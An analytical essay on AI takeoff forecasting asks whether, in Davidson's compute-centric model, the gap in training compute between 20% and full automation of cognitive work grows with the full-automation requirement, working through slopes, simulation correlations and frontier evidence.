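# Does the compute gap between partial and full automation of cognitive work grow with the full-automation requirement?

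## What is the compute gap, and what would it mean for it to scale?

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of human cognitive work to doing all of it. Some forecasters estimate its length from compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI system. They measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, and assume that systems trained with more compute can do more kinds of work. Their forecasts depend mostly on the compute needed to train AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and the compute needed to train AI that can do all of them. The compute gap is the ratio of the second to the first.

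Ajeya Cotra's earlier biological anchors report estimated only the compute needed for full automation, using comparisons with brains and trends in machine learning. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Davidson, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, added the 20% threshold for partial automation. He guessed that full automation takes about 10,000 times as much compute as partial automation, a gap of 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten).

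Nobody knows either quantity to within a factor of ten, and forecasters keep revising them. Someone who greatly lowers their estimate of the compute needed for full automation must then decide whether to leave the gap at 10,000-fold or narrow it too. Narrowing it implies a much faster takeoff.

### Effective compute

Algorithms improve, so an operation spent on training in 2025 buys more than one spent in 2020. Effective compute corrects for this. It equals physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, measured against the algorithms of a fixed year, which for Davidson is 2020. In his illustration one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software, in which case a run of 10²⁶ physical FLOP counts as 10²⁷. Physical compute is in turn money multiplied by what a dollar buys, which gives:

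effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Both requirements are in 2020 units, so better algorithms raise the effective compute available to a developer rather than lowering the requirements. If a forecaster lowers the requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁰, that reflects a different hypothesis about how hard full automation was all along, not a change in the world.

Treating algorithms as a plain multiplier on compute is a simplification. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two measures of algorithmic progress, the reduction in compute needed for the same capability and the gain in capability from the same compute. Only the first gives a multiplier, which may differ between small and large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore writes the multiplier as a function f(C), where the newer algorithm needs compute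 C/f(C) to match what the older one achieves with C.

A reviewer of Davidson's draft had raised the same problem in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, using 2021 measurements by Droppo and Elibol. Droppo and Elibol compared LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, with transformers, the kind behind current language models. The compute an LSTM needed to match a transformer's performance grew as the 1.18th power of the transformer's compute. The reviewer calculated that between 10²⁴ and 10³⁶ FLOP, a constant multiplier would understate the gain from switching to transformers by a factor of about 150.

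If that is right, the size of the gap depends on the reference year. A gap of 4 OOMs in LSTM units is 3.4 OOMs in transformer units. But differences between estimates of the full requirement shrink by the same factor, so changing units doesn't change the relation between gap and requirement, at least where one exponent holds over the whole range.

### The two requirements

The full-automation requirement is the effective compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. The AI may be one system or several. Davidson calls such AI artificial general intelligence (AGI) and calls the requirement the AGI training requirement. The partial-automation requirement is the effective compute needed to train AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks.

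"Can do" here means "can readily perform". To meet this standard, organisations would have to profit from doing the engineering and rearranging their workflows around the AI, and be able to finish within a year if they made it a priority. For example, a model might write good presentations, but only from plans in a special format. If offices would need three years to reorganise so that they could produce such plans, the model does not readily perform the task.

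Cognitive tasks extend well beyond office work. In his full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson includes any part of a workflow that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. A plumber's job therefore contains cognitive tasks: taking in the sights and sounds of the problem, choosing a plan, deciding what to do from one second to the next. He splits work into its smallest subtasks, so that no task is half done, and weights each by what people earned from it in 2020:

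weight of a task = earnings from time spent on that task ÷ all earnings

A lawyer who earns $100 an hour and spends an hour on email adds $100 to the numerator for email. Davidson puts world output at roughly $100 trillion a year and labour's share at about half, so 20% of tasks corresponds to about $10 trillion a year.

Fixing the weights to one year keeps the target constant. When machines take over a task, it becomes cheap and its share of the economy shrinks, so weights that kept updating would discount work as soon as AI had automated it. The drawback is that the percentage depends on the year chosen. The reviewer gave the example of machine translation, which may have an artificially low weight in 2020 because it had become so cheap, and suggested rerunning the analysis with weights from 2000 or 2010 as a check.

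Davidson acknowledges that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. AI might pass 5% through a few isolated successes, such as automated driving, and might already have transformed the economy by 50%. The lower the starting point, the wider the gap, so estimates of the gap are comparable only if they use the same starting point.

In a picture from the roboticist Hans Moravec, cognitive work is a landscape where area represents economic value and height represents the effective compute each task demands (in OOMs). AI progress is a rising sea. The partial-automation requirement is the water level that covers a fifth of the land, the full-automation requirement is the level that covers the last peak, and the gap is the difference in height between them. The reviewer defined the gap as the highest point minus the lowest, which is wider than Davidson's version because his leaves out the rise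 needed to cover the lowest fifth of the land. Under either definition, the picture assumes that a single water level determines which tasks AI can do. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 essay explaining the model to lay readers, makes this assumption explicit by saying that the framework ranks every present and future AI on one scale.

### From the gap to takeoff time

If the gap is a distance, takeoff time is roughly that distance divided by speed:

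takeoff time ≈ gap in OOMs ÷ growth of effective compute in OOMs per year

In Davidson's example, the gap is 6 OOMs. Spending on training grows at 30% a year, FLOP per dollar at 40% and algorithmic efficiency at 40%. Effective compute is the product of these three quantities, so their continuous growth rates add up to 110% a year, or about 0.48 OOMs. Crossing the gap then takes 13 years. Later estimates of growth are higher. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that effective compute from pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, grows more than tenfold a year. At exactly tenfold, or 1 OOM a year, crossing the same gap would take six years.

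The division is rough because the speed changes across the gap. Investors put in more money as AI proves valuable, and AI that can do part of the research speeds up the rest, so the right divisor is the average speed across the whole gap. That average may depend on the full-automation requirement, so takeoff time can vary with the requirement even if the gap does not.

Unlike the gap, takeoff time also depends on the supply of computers. Its two endpoints are defined by what AI could *automate*, and automating a task requires both an AI that can perform it and enough computers to run that AI in place of every person who does it. Davidson expects those computers to be plentiful by the time they matter, except where the full-automation requirement is low, which is also where a narrower gap would shorten the forecast most.

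### The slope

Write T for the base-10 logarithm of the full-automation requirement, S for that of the partial-automation requirement, and G for that of the gap. Dividing two numbers means subtracting their logarithms, so:

G = T − S

Davidson's best guesses are T = 36 and S = 32, so G = 4. The slope is the number of OOMs by which G widens when T rises by one OOM, which equals one minus the number of OOMs by which S rises. The table shows three slopes for a forecaster who lowers T from 36 to 30. The takeoff times assume constant growth of 1 OOM a year.

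| Slope | S at T = 36 | S at T = 30 | G at T = 36 | G at T = 30 | Takeoff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 26 | 4 | 4 | 4 years in both cases |
| 1 | 28 | 28 | 8 | 2 | falls from 8 years to 2 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 29 | 4 | 1 | falls from 4 years to 1 |

With a slope of 0, the gap is independent of T. This assumes more than it may seem to, because the two requirements must then move together, OOM for OOM. In the S columns, S has to drop from 32 to 26 to keep G at 4. Anyone who decides that full automation takes a million times less compute must therefore decide the same about partial automation. That would be sensible in some circumstances. For example, the reviewer thought that artificial networks might match the brain with 1% of its synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If an estimate of T relied on the brain and the reviewer is right, the correction could plausibly lower both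 requirements by a similar amount.

A slope of 1 suits someone who is sure how much compute 20% automation requires and unsure only about the rest. S stays at 28, and the whole revision reduces the gap, from 8 to 2. With a slope of 0.5, each OOM cut from T lowers both S and the gap by half an OOM. In Moravec's landscape, cutting T lowers all the land by the same height if the slope is 0, and lowers the peaks but not the lowlands if the slope is 1. If the slope is 0.5, the lowlands fall half as far as the highest peaks.

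Slopes outside this range are possible but strange. With a slope above 1, partial automation would get harder as full automation got easier, and with a slope below 0, the gap would widen as T fell. A positive slope also can't continue indefinitely as T falls, because automating all the tasks can't take less compute than automating a fifth of them. The gap closes at T = 28 on both of the sloping lines in the table, so each line can only describe a range of T values above 28.

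Most forecasters assign probabilities to many pairs of T and S instead of assuming a single line. The slope is then that of the best-fitting line for G against T across those pairs, which is 1 − Cov(S, T)/Var(T). The covariance measures how much S and T vary together, and the variance measures how much T varies by itself. A forecaster who claims to have assumed no connection could therefore mean either that they drew T and G independently, which gives a slope of 0, or that they drew T and S independently, which gives a slope of 1.

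Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, the code for Davidson's simulation, has separate parameters for the full-automation requirement and the gap. A user who lowers the requirement without changing the gap has chosen a slope of 0, and may not notice. When the code compares short, medium and long timelines, it takes both values from a single sheet, so the user has to consider them together.

### Structural and evidential links

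A positive slope may reflect how AI training works, or it may only reflect which possibilities a forecaster can rule out.

The link is structural if the same cause raises the full-automation requirement and widens the gap. Davidson's main candidate is long-horizon training, in which a model has to "think" for the equivalent of months for each piece of data it learns from. If the hardest tasks need such training and the easiest fifth do not, it raises T but leaves S low, which widens the gap.

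An evidential link exists only in a forecaster's beliefs. Suppose a forecaster thinks gaps of 2, 4 and 6 OOMs are equally likely whatever T is, so the slope is 0. Suppose also that the frontier, meaning the effective compute of the largest training run so far, is 10²⁷, and that AI at the frontier can't yet readily perform 20% of tasks. S must then exceed 27. If T is 36, the three gaps put S at 34, 32 or 30, which are all allowed, so the expected gap stays at 4. If T is 30, they put S at 28, 26 or 24. Only 28 is allowed, so the gap must be 2. The forecaster now expects the gap to be 2 OOMs smaller if T is 30 than if T is 36, an average slope of one third, without having learned of any mechanism that connects the two.

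Lists of arguments about the gap tend to mix the two kinds. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides on the framework, gives "We're close to training AGI!" and the difficulty of automating just 20% of a job as reasons to expect a small gap. Its reasons to expect a big gap include that AGI is far off and that some types of AI cost much more to train than others. Closeness to AGI bears on the gap only by elimination, as in the example above. The claim that training costs differ between types of AI is about the technology, and it would hold whatever the frontier was.

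The evidential link is weak when T is very high, because every plausible gap then fits between the frontier and T. At lower values of T, the link strengthens each time the frontier advances without AI reaching 20%.

Suppose AI eventually reaches 20% at S = 29, and compute grows by 1 OOM a year. On the table's slope-0 line, where the gap is always 4, T is 33 and full automation is four years away. On the slope-0.5 line, T is 30 and full automation is one year away. The failure of earlier systems at 10²⁷ fits both lines equally well, so we cannot choose between them by elimination and need evidence about why the remaining tasks are hard.

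## How does Davidson's takeoff model link the gap to the requirement?

Davidson's model contains no equation linking the gap to the full-automation requirement, because the user enters both. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, the post that announced his draft report, he explains that he interpolates between the requirements for 20% and 100% of tasks to get those for 50% or 80%. Any link between the gap and the full-automation requirement must therefore come from the input values. Davidson chose these by judgement when he paired particular requirements with particular gaps, and sampled them at random when he ran the model 10,000 times. The two methods may not give the same slope of the gap against the requirement.

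### The paired estimates

Davidson's best guess for the gap is 4 OOMs, with a range from about 1 to about 8. He thought gaps below 2 OOMs didn't fit with how AI abilities grow with compute, or with the likelihood that AI will be much better suited to some tasks than to others. Gaps much above 5 OOMs seemed hard to reconcile with how intelligence varies with brain size in humans and chimps. He doesn't refer to the full-automation requirement in this reasoning, and in the *Takeoff speeds report* he describes 4 OOMs as his guess "before taking into account AGI training requirements".

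Once he takes them into account, his guess for the gap becomes 2–3 OOMs if full automation needs only 10³⁰ FLOP, and 5–6 OOMs if it needs 10³⁸ FLOP or more. His summary gives three more pairs of requirement and gap, which he used to compare his forecast dates with Cotra's. The table lists both sets, along with the partial-automation requirement that each pair implies.

| Full-automation requirement (FLOP) | Gap (OOMs) | Implied partial-automation requirement (FLOP) |
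|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 2–3 | 10²⁷–10²⁸ |
| 10³³ | 3 | 10³⁰ |
| 10³⁶ | 4 | 10³² |
| 10³⁸ or more | 5–6 | 10³²–10³³ (at 10³⁸) |
| 10³⁹ | 6 | 10³³ |

As the full-automation requirement rises from 10³³ to 10³⁶, or 3 orders of magnitude (OOMs), the gap widens by 1 OOM, a slope of about 0.33. From 10³⁶ to 10³⁹, the gap widens by 2 OOMs, a slope of about 0.67. The average slope is 0.5. Over the whole range, the compute requirement for full automation grows a millionfold, while the requirement for partial automation and the gap each grow a thousandfold.

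The gap grows more steeply at higher requirements, but the summary's three pairs are weak evidence of this by themselves, because gaps of 3.3, 4.4 and 5.5 would lie on a straight line and still round to 3, 4 and 6. The ranges in the full report are better evidence, since they allow slopes of 0.17 to 0.33 between 10³⁰ and 10³⁶, and 0.5 to 1 between 10³⁶ and 10³⁸. The second range would be lower if Davidson's "10³⁸ or more" referred mainly to requirements well above 10³⁸.

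If the steepening is real, elimination can't fully explain it, because elimination makes the gap grow more slowly as the requirement rises. In the earlier example with gaps of 2, 4 and 6 OOMs, the expected gap rises from 2 OOMs at a requirement of 10³⁰ to 4 at 10³⁴, and then stays at 4 however high the requirement goes. Davidson's gap widens fastest at the high end, where elimination no longer has any effect. So he must also believe that whatever would make full automation take so much compute would leave the easier tasks needing comparatively little.

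When the full-automation requirement is low, Davidson's estimates allow a larger gap than a strict minimum for the partial-automation requirement would. He wanted to put the partial-automation requirement above 10²⁷ FLOP, and probably above 10²⁸, but added that he would lower it if full automation needed only 10³⁰. In that case, a strict minimum of 10²⁸ would cap the gap at 2 OOMs, and the gap would grow faster between 10³⁰ and 10³³ than it does in Davidson's estimates.

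### The eight considerations

Davidson based these numbers on eight considerations, which he weighted from 1 to 5. He called his takeaways "very tentative" and his research on the gap "fairly shallow", even though he ranked the gap second to the full-automation requirement among inputs that are both important and uncertain.

| Consideration | Gap it suggests (OOMs) | Weight | Depends on the full requirement? |
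|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the full requirement | Upper limit only | 5 | Yes, matters most when it is low |
| Limits of AI in 2022 | Tightens the upper limit | 3 | Yes, matters most when it is low |
| Horizon length (thinking time per piece of data) | Over 5 | 2 | Yes, counts for more when it is high |
| Differences in training compute between domains | Over 3, best guess 5, 8 plausible | 4 | Yes, counts for more when it is high |
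| Gains from extra compute within one domain | Over 4, best guess 5 | 3 | No |
| Brain size across animals | Best guess 3, 1 plausible | 2 | No |
| Brain size and IQ among humans | Best guess 2–3, 0.5 plausible | 3 | No |
| Difficulty of automating only part of a job | Smaller than otherwise | 4 | No |

Considerations that depend on the full-automation requirement account for 14 of the 26 points. The upper limit narrows the gap when the requirement is low, and differences in how much compute each kind of training needs matter more when it is high.

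Davidson normally gives horizon length little weight when estimating the gap, because he finds the concept's usefulness debatable and doesn't know whether AI at the 20% mark would use a very different horizon from AGI. But if full automation turned out to require an extremely large amount of compute, he would think that it needed very long horizons. He would still expect training with short horizons to produce a lot of economic value, so he would expect a wide gap.

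Davidson settled on 4 OOMs partly by taking a weighted average of an adjusted version of the table. The published entries give a similar figure. The five rows with numbers average 4.2 if horizon length is entered as 5 and human brains as 2.5, and the difficulty of automating part of a job then lowers that figure.

To reach his higher estimates of 5–6 OOMs, Davidson has to raise the entries as well as change the weights. Raising the weight on horizon length from 2 to 5 only moves the average to 4.3, because the entry in that row is only 5. Replacing the best guess of 5 for differences between domains with the 8 that he considers plausible, for example, brings the average to 5.0. His steep slope at the high end therefore depends on his belief that automation requiring very large amounts of compute would also be very uneven.

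### The correlation in the simulation

The 10,000 runs use random draws instead of the fixed pairs. For most inputs, Davidson chose a conservative value, a best guess and an aggressive value. Half the draws fall between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. He took the full-automation requirement from Cotra's distribution and raised it by 1 OOM because her milestone, AI that transforms the economy, is easier to reach than AGI. He also cut the probability of needing more compute than evolution used from 10% to 4%.

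Davidson then gave the full-automation requirement and the gap a "medium" correlation, because long-horizon training and other compute-heavy approaches link the two structurally. The summary doesn't give a number for "medium". According to Epoch AI's instructions, users of the code set the correlations themselves in a spreadsheet tab. These are rank correlations, which measure how closely the order of the draws for one input matches the order for another.

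A rank correlation is not a slope. For a roughly linear relation, the conversion is approximately:

slope ≈ correlation × (spread of the gap ÷ spread of the full requirement)

where both spreads are standard deviations in OOMs. If the gap runs from 1 to 8 OOMs with a best guess of 4, the sampling method gives it a standard deviation of about 2. Suppose, for illustration, that the standard deviation of the full requirement is 4. A correlation of 0.5 then produces a slope of 0.25, half the average slope in Davidson's paired estimates, and even a perfect correlation produces only 0.5. So a "medium" correlation may represent a considerably weaker link than the one he described when he thought about particular requirements.

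The simulation has another medium correlation, between the full-automation requirement and the growth of AI investment. If AGI is cheap to train, investment starts from a lower base and can grow faster. This affects how quickly the gap is crossed, but not its size. The simulated results therefore show a stronger relation between the requirement and takeoff time than the gap alone would produce.

Davidson later remarked that he had probably set the correlations too high, which makes extreme results too common. A run that draws a low requirement also tends to draw a narrow gap and fast investment, all of which shorten takeoff, and the reverse holds for a run that draws a high requirement. He was referring to the correlations as a group, so we don't know how much he would weaken the one between the requirement and the gap. He added that the problem is partly offset because his sampling method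 never produces values outside the limits he set. But Epoch AI's instructions describe those limits as the 5th and 95th percentiles of a distribution, in which case some draws would fall outside them.

### Redrawing impossible combinations

Some of the simulation's random draws contradicted what Davidson knew about AI at the time. He put the market for AI at $10–100 billion a year, whereas automating 1% of cognitive tasks would be worth about $500 billion. So whenever a draw implied that AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy, or more than 5% of research and development, the simulation kept the full-automation requirement and redrew the other inputs until the contradiction went away.

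Suppose a run draws a requirement of 10³⁰ FLOP and a gap of 6 OOMs. AI could then do 20% of tasks after 10²⁴ FLOP of training, less than the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Davidson gave for the largest training run as of July 2022. The simulation therefore keeps the requirement but redraws the gap, usually ending up with a narrower one. If a run draws a requirement of 10³⁸ FLOP and the same gap, the 20% threshold is 10³² FLOP and the simulation keeps both values. The rule thus removes wide gaps mostly where the requirement is low. Because of this evidential link, the gap would tend to grow with the requirement in the simulation even if Davidson had set the correlation between them to zero.

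Redrawing lowers the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3. The correlation can't explain that drop, because a rank correlation changes which gaps are paired with which requirements but not the overall distribution of gaps. Because the rule barely affects runs with high requirements, the gap probably narrows by more than 0.7 OOMs in runs with low requirements. Davidson also ran the simulation with requirements centred on 10³¹ instead of 10³⁶. More of those draws lie close to the 2022 frontier, so the rule should reject wide gaps more often.

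Not every rejected draw had too wide a gap. The simulation also varies how much easier R&D is to automate than the rest of the economy. If a draw makes R&D much easier to automate, AI can pass the 5% limit for R&D while still under 1% for the economy as a whole. The redraw might then fix the problem by changing that input and leave the gap much as it was.

Davidson did not redraw the full-automation requirement because Cotra had already adjusted her distribution for the fact that AI did not seem close to transforming the economy, and adjusting it again would count the same evidence twice. This precaution is reasonable, but it has a large effect on the link between the gap and the requirement. When a low requirement clashes with a wide gap, one of them has to be wrong, but the simulation always keeps the requirement and redraws the gap. If Davidson had redrawn the requirement as well, some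 of the clashes would have ended with a higher requirement and the same wide gap.

When Davidson sets out the strongest case for a slow takeoff, he suggests using the gap to put a lower limit on the requirement, instead of using the requirement to put an upper limit on the gap. Someone confident that the gap is at least 5 OOMs and that 20% automation takes at least 10²⁷ FLOP should conclude that full automation takes at least 10³² FLOP. Which way to reason depends on which estimate deserves more confidence. The evidence for both is poor, so it's hard to justify adjusting only one of them.

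The 1% and 5% limits are also out of date. They describe AI in 2022 and early 2023, and AI now does far more of the work of AI research. A rerun of the simulation would need new limits as well as a new frontier.

Davidson ranked the inputs by how much they matter, moving each from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the others fixed. The full-automation requirement came first and the gap second. This test leaves out both the correlation and the redrawing, and it assumes a slope of 0 because the gap stays fixed when the requirement changes. If the gap narrows when the requirement falls, the requirement matters even more than this test shows.

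### The reviewer's objections

To capture this, David Schneider-Joseph, who wrote *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, asked for the correlation between takeoff time and each input, and each pair of inputs, across all the simulated runs, with the inputs free to vary together. His main complaint, however, was about the evidence for the size of the gap. He rated this problem as highly severe and thought Davidson might be underestimating the gap.

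He objected most to evidence from within a single domain, such as the extra compute needed to get from a middling amateur to the best Go player. Such evidence could overstate the gap if it includes skill levels at which nobody earns a living. It could also understate the gap because it ignores differences between domains, and AI had already crossed the whole human range in some domains before entering it in others. Davidson concedes the second point in the full report, where he treats the within-domain figure as a soft lower limit, but he still gives it a weight of 3.

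Schneider-Joseph accepted that brain size and IQ deserve some weight, but only as lower limits on the gap. He pictured tasks on a chart, with the IQ a human needs for each task on one axis and its relative difficulty for machines on the other. Comparisons between human brains measure movement along the IQ axis. AI has to move diagonally, from tasks that are low on both axes to tasks that are high on both, and that should take longer. He added that averaging lower limits makes no sense, because if one line of evidence shows that the gap is at least 2 OOMs and another shows that it is at least 5, then it is at least 5.

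He was also wary of narrowing the gap to account for the difficulty of automating part of a job. That difficulty delays the use of AI, and he doubted that a smaller gap could always substitute for a delay. Growth that feeds on itself can accelerate without limit only if the delay between inventing something and using it shrinks towards zero. A model with a small gap and no delay could therefore behave quite differently from one with a large gap and long delays. He wanted Davidson to either justify the substitution or model the delays directly.

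Schneider-Joseph also questioned Davidson's assumption that a larger brain, like a larger AI model, needs proportionately more data to learn from. He knew of some evidence for this across species but none among humans, and said that dropping the assumption would halve the lower limit from human brains. This does little to offset his other objections, because he regarded that limit as very loose anyway.

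Schneider-Joseph didn't say how large he thought the gap was, but the table of considerations allows a rough calculation. Removing the within-domain row and using the brain estimates only as lower limits leaves about 5 OOMs for differences between domains and over 5 for horizon length. If the gap were 5 OOMs at a requirement of 10³⁶, it would be larger and would also grow faster with the requirement. The upper limit would still keep the gap to 2–3 OOMs at 10³⁰, whatever the other evidence suggests, so the average slope between the two requirements would rise from 0.25 to about 0.4. If Davidson accepted these objections, all four considerations that don't depend on the full requirement would have less influence.

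Schneider-Joseph thought there was a good chance that new algorithmic tricks, of a kind Davidson's model can't represent, would make takeoff much faster than Davidson predicted. But if something like the model did apply, he expected a slower takeoff because he thought the gap was wider.

Davidson took up some of this. In the published report, he uses Moravec's landscape to explain the gap and credits Schneider-Joseph for the suggestion. The draft that Schneider-Joseph read seems to have given a single estimate of about 4 OOMs for differences between domains, while the published table gives a lower limit of 3, a best guess of 5 and a plausible value of 8. Davidson's overall best guess for the gap is still 4 OOMs.

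Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, put his median for the gap at 3–4 OOMs and use 3.5 to calculate takeoff time. The slides are undated, and 3.5 lies between his best guess of 4 and the simulation's 3.3, so it may not reflect new evidence. If 3.5 is a revision, it goes in the opposite direction from the one Schneider-Joseph recommended.

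## Do the limits of existing AI make a low requirement imply a narrow gap?

Existing AI can't yet do 20% of tasks, so the gap must lie between the compute developers have already used and the compute full automation requires. If full automation requires only slightly more compute than developers have already used, the gap must be narrow. Davidson gave this argument more weight than any other when he estimated the gap.

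Write F for the base-10 logarithm of the frontier. The argument then has three steps:

1. AI trained at the frontier cannot readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks.
2. AI trained with more effective compute can do more tasks, so the partial-automation requirement lies above the frontier: S > F.
3. The gap is G = T − S, so G < T − F.

The gap is therefore smaller than the distance from the frontier to full automation. In July 2022, the largest training run had used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which makes F about 24.5. If full automation takes 10³⁶ FLOP, the gap must be under 11.5 OOMs. If it takes 10³⁰, the gap must be under 5.5. The *Takeoff speeds report* rounds 11.5 to 12, while Davidson's summary mistakenly gives 7.5. That cap would follow from a partial requirement of 3 × 10²⁸, a figure he derives in the full report, so he may have mixed up the two.

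A cap of 11.5 OOMs doesn't rule out any gap that Davidson considered plausible, so he looked for a tighter one. From reading papers on how performance grows with compute and playing with GPT-2 and GPT-3, he judged that even 10²⁷ FLOP, 300 times the 2022 frontier, wouldn't be enough for AI to reach 20%. This lowers the caps to 9 OOMs for a requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP and 3 OOMs for 10³⁰.

Davidson also tried a cruder method. The market estimates he found suggested that the value of AI doubled about every two years, and in that time the largest training runs grew about tenfold. He generously assumed that the AI of 2022 could readily add $500 billion a year to the economy, or 1% of tasks. Getting from 1% to 20% takes just over four doublings, each requiring one OOM of compute, which puts the partial requirement above 3 × 10²⁸. The caps are then 7.5 and 1.5 OOMs. Davidson didn't know how reliable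 the market estimates were, and he noted that each OOM might add more value than the last, in which case AI would reach 20% sooner.

### How elimination produces a correlation

Suppose a forecaster thinks every gap between 1 and 8 OOMs is equally likely, whatever the full-automation requirement is. They then accept that the partial-automation requirement must be above 10²⁷, and rule out every gap that conflicts with this. The table shows the average remaining gap for this lower bound and for a lower bound of 3 × 10²⁸.

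| Full-automation requirement (FLOP) | Widest gap left if S > 27 | Average gap if S > 27 | Average gap if S > 28.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 3 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 10³² | 5 | 3 | 2.25 |
| 10³⁴ | 7 | 4 | 3.25 |
| 10³⁶ | 8 | 4.5 | 4.25 |
| 10³⁸ | 8 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The forecaster initially expected the same gap at every full requirement, but now expects 4.5 OOMs at 10³⁶ and only 2 at 10³⁰. With the minimum partial requirement at 10²⁷, each extra OOM of full requirement between 10²⁸ and 10³⁵ raises the largest possible gap by 1 OOM and the average gap by half an OOM. Above 10³⁵, the forecaster's whole original range of gaps is possible, so the average stops growing.

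Elimination is enough to explain the lower half of Davidson's estimates. His best guess for the gap falls by 1–2 OOMs, from 4 at 10³⁶ to 2–3 at 10³⁰, and elimination in this example produces a drop of 2.5. The example spreads probability more evenly than Davidson would. A distribution that peaks at his best guess of 4 and falls in straight lines to zero at 1 and 8 averages 4.3 at 10³⁶ and 2.3 at 10³⁰, which is within his range of 2–3. So his narrow gap at 10³⁰ is not evidence that he saw a structural link, though his wider gaps above 10³⁶ are.

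The link that elimination creates between the requirement and the gap depends on what the forecaster knows about the technology. If the technology were the same but the largest training run so far had used only 10¹⁵ FLOP, and nobody could say anything about larger ones, every gap from 1 to 8 would remain possible at a requirement of 10³⁰ FLOP, and the average would be 4.5 there too.

The limits of existing AI can still force someone who lowers the full-automation requirement to narrow the gap. Suppose someone shares Davidson's best guesses of T = 36 and S = 32, then learns that brains do their work with a millionth of the computation they had assumed. They have a good reason to lower both requirements by 6 OOMs, to T = 30 and S = 26, and keep the gap at 4. But if AI trained with 10²⁷ FLOP can't do 20% of tasks, S = 26 is too low, and they can keep T = 30 only by narrowing the gap to under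 3 OOMs.

They could also decide that T isn't 30. In the example, two sevenths of the range of gaps remains possible at 10³⁰, and all of it remains possible at 10³⁶. A forecaster who initially thought the two requirements equally likely should now think 10³⁶ three and a half times as likely as 10³⁰. Davidson's simulation leaves out this adjustment and changes the gap instead.

### Davidson's concession

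Davidson's willingness to lower his minimum if full automation took only 10³⁰ FLOP weakens the argument, but he was right to allow for it. In 2022, people had observed only that AI trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP couldn't automate 20% of tasks. Davidson set his minimum 2.5 OOMs higher, at 10²⁷, based on his sense of how much AI improves with each OOM. But if T is 30, AI has to go from under 1% of tasks to all of them in 5.5 OOMs, rather than the 11.5 it has if T is 36. It must then improve about twice as much per OOM on average, so a forecaster who assumes T = 30 can't also assume the slower pace that produced the minimum.

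Davidson's cruder method can be used to estimate the correction roughly. At the old pace, AI needed about 4 OOMs to get from 1% to 20%. At double the pace it needs 2, which puts the partial requirement near 10²⁶·⁵ and the gap at about 3.5 OOMs. His guess of 2–3 OOMs implies a partial requirement of 10²⁷ to 10²⁸, so he seems to have lowered his minimum by less than the cruder method implies.

Using only what people had observed in 2022 has a similar effect. If the minimum is 3 × 10²⁴, the average gap in the example is 3.25 OOMs for a requirement of 10³⁰ and still 4.5 for 10³⁶, so the difference shrinks from 2.5 OOMs to 1.25. On the 2022 evidence, then, about half of the correlation came from an extrapolation that would be doubtful if the requirement were low.

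### What changes when AI reaches 20%

Once AI can do 20% of tasks, S is known, because it is the effective compute of the first system to reach that threshold. T is then the only unknown in G = T − S, so G rises one-for-one with T, a slope of 1. This holds over the whole range, including the high requirements that elimination did not affect, whether or not the technology has any structural link between S and T.

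In practice, nobody will observe the exact moment when AI reaches 20% automation. Suppose AI trained with 10²⁷ FLOP clearly falls short of 20% and AI trained with 10²⁸ FLOP clearly passes it. If T is 30, the gap is then at least 2 OOMs, because the second system passed, and at most 3, because the first fell short. If T is 36, the gap is between 8 and 9 OOMs.

Before AI reaches 20% automation, a forecaster can combine T with evidence about the gap to estimate when it will. Afterwards, they can add the gap to S to estimate T. If S is 28, Davidson's best guess of 4 OOMs implies that full automation takes 10³² FLOP, a ten-thousandth of his median of 10³⁶. Keeping that median would require a gap of 8 OOMs, the top of his range.

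### The frontier in 2026

To know which of these situations applies, forecasters need to measure the current frontier in the same units as Davidson's requirements, FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of physical compute. Multiplying this by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2020 gives the run's effective compute, but estimates of that gain differ widely.

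| Basis for the gain in efficiency, 2020 to 2025 | Gain | Grok 4 in 2020 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 2.5 years, Davidson's cautious assumption | 4 | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| Doubling every year, roughly what he took the observed rate to be | 32 | 1.6 × 10²⁸ |
| Small-scale experiments covering 2019 to 2025 | 44 | 2.2 × 10²⁸ |

The last row uses results from *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026). They trained models on different combinations of a public model-building recipe and a public collection of training text from each year, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better models by 3.7, which makes 44 if the two multiply. Davidson's framework doesn't account for data separately. If better data doesn't count as a better algorithm, the gain is only 3.7 and Grok 4's figure falls to about 2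 × 10²⁷.

Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, 50 million times less than Grok 4, and many improvements help more at larger scales. Davidson (2026) illustrates this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. The design might save 10% of training compute at 10²⁰ FLOP but make training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Small experiments would miss most of that gain, so 44 is probably too low for a run the size of Grok 4.

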